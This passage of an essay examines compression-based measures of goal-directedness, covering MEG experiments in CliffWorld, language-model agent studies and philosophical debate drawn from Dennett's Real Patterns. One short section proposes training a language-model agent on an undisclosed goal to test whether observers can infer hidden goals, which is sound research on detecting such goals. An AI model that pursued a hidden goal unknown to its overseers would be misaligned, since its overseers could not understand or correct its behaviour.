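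The two-part code had no rival device explanation for the robot whose steering pulls to the right. A rule such as "always turn right" would compete directly with the goal of turning right. But the comparison depends on which goals and devices the observer allows, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the same point about goal-directedness in general. For example, a device explanation of the triangle that turns at walls beat four goals about balloons, but Orseau and colleagues didn't include "avoid walls" among the goals. All four goals had the same weight, so the experiments also didn't test whether giving complicated goals less weight improves the answer.

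### Measuring goal-directedness without charging for the goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* keeps only the second part of the code. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the average number of bits saved by coding actions with a goal's maximum-entropy policy instead of as uniform random choices. β is set to the value that saves the most bits. Suppose a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it otherwise. The policy for the goal of getting the cheese then saves 0.28 bits per decision, and it would save a full bit if the mouse always moved towards the cheese. The robot with 18 right turns has a MEG of 10.6 bits for counting right turns, compared with a g of 12.3 bits.

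Because β can be negative, a policy that fails as completely as possible scores as high as one that succeeds. A robot that turns left at 18 of the 20 forks also gets 10.6 bits for the goal of turning right, whereas its g is almost zero. The paper notes that one could give such policies a negative score instead, but uses the unsigned version for simplicity. The unsigned score therefore doesn't assume that an agent is good at achieving its goal, and can't be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

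If the length of the goal's description isn't counted, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score on a degenerate utility function. The paper avoids this by letting utility depend only on chosen variables, such as the agent's position, and not on its actions. It mentions penalising complex utility functions as an alternative.

The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind pushes it towards the edge with probability 0.3. The goal is worth 10 points, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. The experimenters measured MEG both for this reward and for the best utility function over squares that a small neural network could find.

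They first made the agent act at random some of the time. The table gives their results in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Share of random actions | Actual reward | Fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. But at 10% random actions, the fitted function scores eleven times as high as the reward the agent was mostly pursuing, which is harder to accept. The difference is 23.7 nats, or about 34 bits, per run. Stating the function with even one bit for each of the 40 squares would take 40 bits, so including its description length could cancel its advantage for a single run. Over many runs, the advantage would grow while the description length stayed the same.

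In the second experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the actual reward was 37.8 with one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. A larger region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the fitted utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a function that rewarded only those squares fitted its behaviour better. An observer who chose the goal with the highest MEG would have inferred a narrower goal than the agent had. Choosing the shortest two-part code could lead to the same mistake whenever the extra evidence for the narrower goal outweighs the extra length needed to describe it.

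The search for a fitted function isn't reliable either. With a single goal square, the function it found scored only 34.3, while the actual reward scored 37.8, so the search had probably settled on a local optimum. Scores also depend on where the agent spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of the world and get very different scores.

### Language-model agents

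Since 2025, people have used language models to infer goals and have also wanted to know the goals of language models themselves. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write reward functions as code and improved them by evolutionary search until they explained expert behaviour. The method found accurate rewards for simulated robots, a grid world with instructions and Android phone tasks, and training on these rewards produced strong policies. Since each reward function is a program, its length could be used directly as the length of the first part of a two-part code.

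*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also continue the work on goals in the form of automata. A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards as it changes state. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as a way to reconstruct the objectives that human feedback has built into a model.

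Studies of language models' behaviour have mostly started from a known goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their abilities to pursue a given goal, and estimates those abilities from smaller subtasks. This separates lack of effort from lack of skill, whereas the two-part code combines them in a single score.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a target square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest the model may associate keys with progress in games.

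A two-part code could test whether "collect keys" belongs in the description of the model's goal. Suppose that half of all non-optimal moves would lead towards the key by chance, but 75% actually do. Using the true share to encode these moves saves 0.19 bits per move. If the "collect keys" clause takes 20 bits to state, including it shortens the total code only after about 106 non-optimal moves. With fewer, the shortest description omits the clause and the moves are encoded as mistakes.

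Arghal and colleagues also examined whether the model's mistakes came from wrong beliefs. They trained a small network to decode a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The two-part code scores a policy using an environment prior that the observer chooses, so an agent that acts competently given its own false map could look incompetent under the observer's prior.

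Using the decoded maps wouldn't have shortened the description overall. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, averaged across grid sizes, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. The maps did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the target, but that also makes more moves count as optimal, and a code would need extra bits to account for this.

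### Experiments that are still missing

Nobody appears to have calculated Kosoy's weight for a real agent, or used a baseline that favours simple policies in general. DISS and MEG compare a goal with random actions, and Orseau and colleagues compare it with one small family of reactive rules. None of the experiments includes a penalty for the computation that a goal's planner needs, although the theory suggests that this penalty determines whether a goal can shorten the policy's description by more than a constant number of bits.

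The robots also had no obvious habits that could be mistaken for their goals. A suitable test would give an agent a known goal and an equally regular habit, like the delivery robot that collects parcels and keeps left, and check which one the shortest code returns. Another test would be to infer an agent's goal in one environment and use it to predict its behaviour in a second, where several explanations that fit the first equally well make different predictions.

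Researchers could train a language-model agent to pursue a goal that its instructions don't mention, and give only its actions to the people inferring the goal. They could then compare the shortest description with the goal used in training and with the agent's behaviour on tasks unlike those it trained on. No published experiment appears to have done this with a two-part code.

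## Is a goal found by compression a real feature of the agent?

Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about beliefs. Some hold that beliefs are structures in the brain, and others that they are convenient fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) took a position between these two, holding that beliefs and desires belong to a pattern in what people do. He used data compression to explain what makes a pattern real.

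### Black bars under noise

Dennett's first example is a set of six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. One program produced all six by printing rows that alternate ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars. The program also changed some dots at random, more in some pictures than in others. The bars are obvious in the cleanest picture, and nobody can see them in the noisiest.

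For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The bit map describes a picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits for his example, a picture of bars. Another description gives the rule for the bars, followed by a list of the dots that break it.

Suppose stating the rule and the number of exceptions takes 40 bits. The sender then locates the exceptions with an index, as in the goal code.

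| Dots that break the rule | Index (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 110 |
| 10% | 418 | 458 |
| 25% | 726 | 766 |
| 50% | 899 | 939 |

At 50% noise, a description that uses the rule is longer than the bit map. By Dennett's test, the bars are no longer there, even though the same program printed them.

He also considers naming the pictures A to F and sending only a letter. The letter is short because it only has to distinguish six pictures. A general code needs a name for every possible picture, so its longest names take as many bits as the bit map. For the same reason, a degenerate utility function saves no bits when the policy has no regularity.

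The parts of Dennett's example correspond closely to those of the two-part code:

| Pictures | Policies |
|---|---|
| Bit map | Naming the policy under a uniform baseline |
| Rule for the bars | Utility function |
| Amount of noise | Threshold |
| List of exceptions | Index |

Dennett notes that people describing a picture sometimes want every dot, sometimes only "bars with 25% noise", and sometimes just "bars". For a policy, these descriptions correspond to the full code, the goal with its threshold, and the goal alone. Someone who asks what an agent wants usually needs only the goal, but the length of the full code determines which goal to choose.

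### Predicting a chess player made of dots

Dennett's second example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule to every cell can predict the grid's future perfectly.

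You can predict the Game of Life more quickly by following whole shapes instead of individual cells, though stray debris sometimes spoils the prediction. For example, five-cell shapes called gliders travel diagonally across the grid, and shapes called eaters can destroy a glider in four steps. A large enough arrangement of shapes can work as a general-purpose computer. Dennett cites an estimate of about 10^13 cells for one that can also copy itself.

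If such a computer is playing chess, an observer who knows how to read its moves from the cells can predict its next move by asking which one would help it win. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and expecting it to act sensibly on them. The prediction fails if the program plays badly or debris breaks the machine, but it takes far less work than updating trillions of cells.

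Kosoy has said that one might see her 2020 definition of goal-directedness as formalising the intentional stance. She wrote that both the utility function and the environment prior should be simple because taking the stance is "only useful if it results in compression".

In the Game of Life, though, the stance mainly saves time. A sender can describe the whole history of the grid by giving the rule and the starting state, at one bit per cell. A million further steps add almost nothing to this message, because the receiver can compute them. Knowing that the machine plays chess may shorten the description of the starting state, but its main value is that a person can guess the next move without doing the computation. The two-part code can instead require more computation, since its receiver may have to check every policy to find those that score high enough. Penalizing computation brings the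 code closer to Dennett's purpose, but his observer also accepts wrong predictions in return for less work, whereas the code must reproduce the policy exactly.

The intentional stance also ascribes beliefs to the agent, but the basic two-part code uses an environment prior that the sender and receiver already share. The sender could instead state a different prior for each agent, as in Kosoy's ADAM, but then a false belief might explain a robot's odd left turn as briefly as a preference does.

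Dennett's test for a real pattern also differs in that it covers any regularity. A picture with every dot reversed still has perfect bars, and a robot that always keeps left in identical corridors has a real habit. Passing the test therefore doesn't make something a goal. Using the intentional stance is justified only if it predicts better, or with less computation, than a description of the mechanism.

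### When two observers disagree

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates a lot of noise. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so his pattern is more complicated but makes fewer errors. Brown says his pattern is more real, and Jones answers that he is getting just as rich with less effort. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling either wrong.

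The two-part code chooses between Jones's and Brown's patterns because it counts a bit of pattern the same as a bit of noise. If Jones's pattern fails for 25% of 900 dots and Brown's for 5%, Brown's index of exceptions is 472 bits shorter. His full description is therefore shorter unless his pattern takes at least 472 more bits to state. Jones's reply concerns the effort of using a pattern, which the code ignores unless it also counts computation.

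In Dennett's harder case, Jones and Brown interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella, and neither interpretation is clearly better. The two mostly agree, but where they differ, sometimes Jones predicts correctly and sometimes Brown does, with no pattern to show who will be right next. Dennett says that both interpretations could be reliable and compact in the long run, and that there need not be a deeper fact that makes one of them true.

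Compression can sometimes break such a tie by finding a third description. Suppose a robot passes 1,000 forks. Jones says it wants to follow red signs, and Brown says it wants the smoother road. At 800 forks both goals favour the same turn, and the robot takes that turn 760 times. At the other 200 the goals conflict, and the robot follows each goal 100 times. Each goal therefore fits 860 turns and needs an index of about 580 bits. If each goal takes 30 bits to state, each description takes about 610 bits, leaving out the threshold.

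A utility function could instead give one point for following a red sign and one for taking the smoother road. Where the two conflict, either turn earns one point, so the index needs one bit for each of those 200 turns. Where they agree, locating the 40 exceptions takes 225 bits. Even if the combined goal takes 60 bits to state, the total is only 485 bits. Jones and Brown were too confident about the forks where they disagreed, and an observer who gave each turn even odds there would do better than either.

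The combined goal shortens the total description only if there are enough conflicts. Suppose there are 20, split evenly between the two goals, and the robot makes the expected turn at 95% of the other forks. Combining the goals then shortens the index by about 23 bits but adds 30 bits to the statement of the goal. The two original goals remain tied, and either one gives a shorter total description than the combined goal.

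Ella's case could well be like this. Dennett supposes that Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. This is one prediction among thousands, so it has almost no effect on the length of either description, however much it matters to Ella. Someone who could help her should consider how bad each mistake would be, rather than wait to find out which description is shorter. Failing to prevent a suicide is much worse than offering help she didn't need.

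The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that disagreements between interpretations were more like the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison fits two utility functions that differ only in scale and zero point, because they always lead to the same choices. But the rival interpretations Dennett describes make different predictions, as do goals that score equally well in one environment and lead to different behavior in another.

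### If the goal is whatever gives the shortest code

One response is that having a goal just means being well described by it. Economists often treat preferences this way. When they say that a shopper prefers tea to coffee, they may only be summarising what the shopper buys at various prices. Ross argues in *The intentional stance and revealed preference* (2025) that Dennett's intentional stance provides the best defence of the core method of mainstream microeconomics. He also writes, in *Two philosophical blind spots in the pedagogy of undergraduate economics* (2025), that philosophers of cognitive science are coming to see preferences and beliefs as things people attribute from outside, rather than as representations inside the head.

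This view explains why someone can attribute goals to people, companies and chess programs without knowing how they work. It also avoids assuming a hidden goal that makes no difference to what the agent would do.

But if the shortest code defines the goal, the inferred goal can't be mistaken, yet people do discover that they were mistaken about goals. Suppose two goals give equally short codes for the watering device, and its owner then fits a larger tank. The device now behaves as only one of the goals predicts. A defender of the view could say that the modified device is a new agent with its own shortest code. That is consistent, but it gives up one of the main reasons for wanting to know the device's goal, which was to predict its behavior after the change.

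### Adding conditions to compression

Other philosophers agree that a real pattern must compress the data but don't think this is enough. James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed that people should recognise only the patterns they need for a complete description of the data. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, simplify this definition to two conditions. The pattern must carry information about some data set, and no simpler pattern can reproduce that data set on its own.

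Suñé and Martínez show that these two conditions let in patterns that nobody needs. Their example data set is 600 megabytes of random digits written out twice. The first 200 megabytes of those digits are a real pattern, since they occur twice. But those digits with 200 megabytes of unrelated noise added also meet both conditions, because the combination still helps to describe the data and nothing shorter than 600 megabytes can reproduce the whole data set.

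Their repair compares patterns with one another. A pattern Q is dispensable for data D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q),

where K(D | P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it has P as an input. In other words, a simpler pattern already provides everything that Q contributes. The padded pattern fails this test because the original 200 megabytes do the same work.

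The test removes padding from a goal but does not remove habits. The shortest program for the delivery robot's policy was about 470 bits long, and the parcel rule and the keep-left rule each took about 30 bits to state. The program needs 440 bits given the parcel rule and 410 given both rules. Neither rule makes the other unnecessary, so both are real patterns. The goal "reward exactly this policy" also passes, to within a few bits, because nothing much simpler can reproduce the policy. The saving in the two-part code is a better test here, because this degenerate goal saves nothing when the baseline favours simple policies.

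Suñé and Martínez also object to using two-part codes to pick out patterns. These codes separate everything regular in the data from everything random, but scientists usually look for one regularity at a time. For example, it is useful to know the locations of CpG islands, stretches of DNA where a certain pair of bases is common, even though this isn't enough to reconstruct the genome. A goal is also a partial pattern, since wanting parcels explains only some of the robot's turns. The index can encode the rest if the goal code's utility functions can't express habits.

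Tyler Millhouse considers the interpretation that comes before any compression, and argues that the more complex it has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The Santa Fe Institute illustrates his argument with researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. The researchers wanted to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data.

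Interpreting a policy includes deciding which physical events count as actions and observations. If an observer relabelled the two left turns of the robot that turned left at the fifth and thirteenth of twenty forks, the robot would have a perfect score for right turns. This would save the 7.7 bits of the index, but stating which two forks to relabel takes 7.6 bits. If the observer doesn't count those bits, any system can appear to serve any goal. With a long enough dictionary, the changing temperature of a stone can be translated into the moves of a chess champion. Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life is different because one fixed dictionary works for every move it will ever make.

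McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that any condition of this kind can work. He argues that a data set is always the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder, and that since the world causes all of the data, it must also cause each part. He concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to reality. He points out that scientists find several causes in one data set. For example, sea level follows the shape of the spinning earth, with broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity and smaller variations due to tides, currents and wind.

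The world causes the data, but it doesn't seem to me to follow that the world causes every part of a description of the data. For example, the robot's turns can also be described as the sum of some coin tosses made in another country and a list of corrections. The corrections have to undo the tosses, so the tosses contribute nothing, and nothing about the robot caused them to appear in the sum. The two-part code reflects this because such a description is no shorter than the bit map.

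McAllister separately argues against using compression to test whether a pattern is real. By changing the other influences on the data, an experimenter can add enough noise to hide a pattern that has a real cause, and can make a pattern that nothing caused give the shorter description. But for the uncaused pattern to save many bits, the experimenter has to arrange the other influences to follow it, which gives the pattern a cause. Without such an arrangement, the probability of saving k bits is at most 2^−k.

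The argument does show that compression can miss a real cause. A robot might have the goal of collecting parcels but steer so badly that "pulls to the right" describes its turns better than the goal does. The shortest description would then include almost nothing about the goal, even though the robot has it.

### Goals as causes inside the agent

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. In Dennett's account of this view, behaviour is like the noisy pictures because a clean pattern in the brain produces it, but errors partly hide that pattern. If the same is true of goals, a short code would be evidence of a goal, but the goal itself would be whatever inside the agent produces the behaviour.

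Dennett replies with pictures that show nearly the same bars but were made differently. A program scatters black dots around five centres, leaving the edges blurred. It then repeatedly picks three dots in a vertical line and gives all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appear, although no step draws an edge. Dennett thinks selection can produce orderly behaviour in a similar way. A bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and an animal could act as if it followed a sensible rule that its brain doesn't store.

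The two kinds of picture differ slightly, because the second process more often puts an edge one dot out of place. Dennett says it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bars. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict more pictures from the same program, but not for someone about to change the program. An instruction to draw bars eight dots wide would alter the first process in an obvious way, but the second has no setting for bar width.

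Dennett holds that his patterns have causal powers. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than its lettering does. He counts a difference like this as a causal power, and one can test it by changing the sign. The same kind of test works for goals. If someone moves a parcel, a robot whose goal is to get parcels will change its route, while a robot that follows a printed list of turns won't.

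When the robot can see the parcels, its policy already includes how it responds when they are moved, so the two-part code can use this evidence. The code can't use evidence from changing the robot itself. One robot might store a reward for parcels, while another with the same policy stores an enormous table of responses. Changing one number could make the first robot collect bottles instead, but the second would need a new table. Fodor's view explains why people would say that only the first robot has a goal they can edit. It is a less convincing reason to deny that the second pursues parcels, since that robot will also find them wherever they are.

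*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives two reasons to doubt that goals can be found by looking inside an agent. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a goal can depend on things outside the agent. For example, a mouse might search for cheese while representing only something yellow. The paper also reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Separate classifiers predicted from a network's weights which task it had learned, but did no better than chance.

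The variety of mechanisms makes a general goal detector hard to build, but it doesn't show that a particular agent lacks an internal goal. Pendulum clocks and quartz clocks have little in common inside, yet each has a part that keeps time. The experiment is also weak evidence that the weights contain no trace of the task. A network's weights determine its answers, so if the two tasks call for different answers, one could identify the task by running the network on examples. The classifiers failed to extract that information from the raw weights. The mouse is a better objection, because "yellow things" and "cheese" give the same code wherever all the yellow things are cheese. Looking inside the mouse would favour "yellow things", which is the wrong description if we mean cheese by its goal.

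### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats calling something an agent as a form of compression that people choose for its predictive power. One of his examples is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. In his account, a control theorist would model tubes that adjust towards a set level, and a computer scientist would model a distributed search. A developmental biologist would see a goal, while a cognitive scientist would probably deny that the mould is an agent, since it has no working memory or representation of the maze. Hallgren concludes that none of these descriptions is simply wrong, and that they reflect different predictive aims rather than inherent properties of the mould.

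Some of the disagreement disappears once researchers in each field specify what they want to predict. An equation for the flow in each tube and an estimate of how the search time grows with the size of the maze compress different data, so both can be right. But Hallgren also lists predictions that conflict. The cognitive scientist expects the mould not to learn from earlier mazes, and the biologist expects it to adapt to new challenges in ways that simple feedback would not produce. Experiments can test these claims whatever purpose each description was chosen for, and a description that predicts the results wrongly needs more exceptions.

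*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* goes further, arguing that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. Some of its examples are less of a problem for the two-part code than for the definitions it criticises. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so even a random walk looks optimal. In the two-part code, every policy is then in the at-least-as-good set, so g is zero and stating the goal doesn't shorten the description. The same happens if a mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it turns.

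Another objection is that a goal can always be made more specific. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and a mouse might want cheese, or only this piece of cheese. The code can separate these goals if the environment prior includes matches or mazes in which the goals favour different actions. Otherwise it selects the goal with the shorter description, which is a sensible default but isn't evidence that the agent has that goal.

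The paper also argues that inferring agents' goals becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another. This seriously limits measurement in practice, but it doesn't make the result subjective. Similarly, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, but each object has a definite complexity once we choose a description language.

The paper's main conclusion is that a measurement shows how a system relates to the model used to study it. This is true of the two-part code, but many objective quantities are also relative. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but everyone who measures from the platform gets the same answer. Likewise, observers who agree on the utility function, environment prior, baseline and language will calculate the same saving.

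They may still have reason to disagree about the baseline. For the robot that turned right at all twenty forks, counting right turns saved 15 bits against the uniform baseline. An observer who knows that steering often pulls to the right might give that list of turns a baseline probability of 1/8. Then g is only 3 bits, less than the 5 bits needed to state the goal, so the goal saves nothing. Both observers have calculated correctly, but they expect different behavior from a robot without a goal. They could find out whose expectation is closer by testing the steering of other robots from the same factory.
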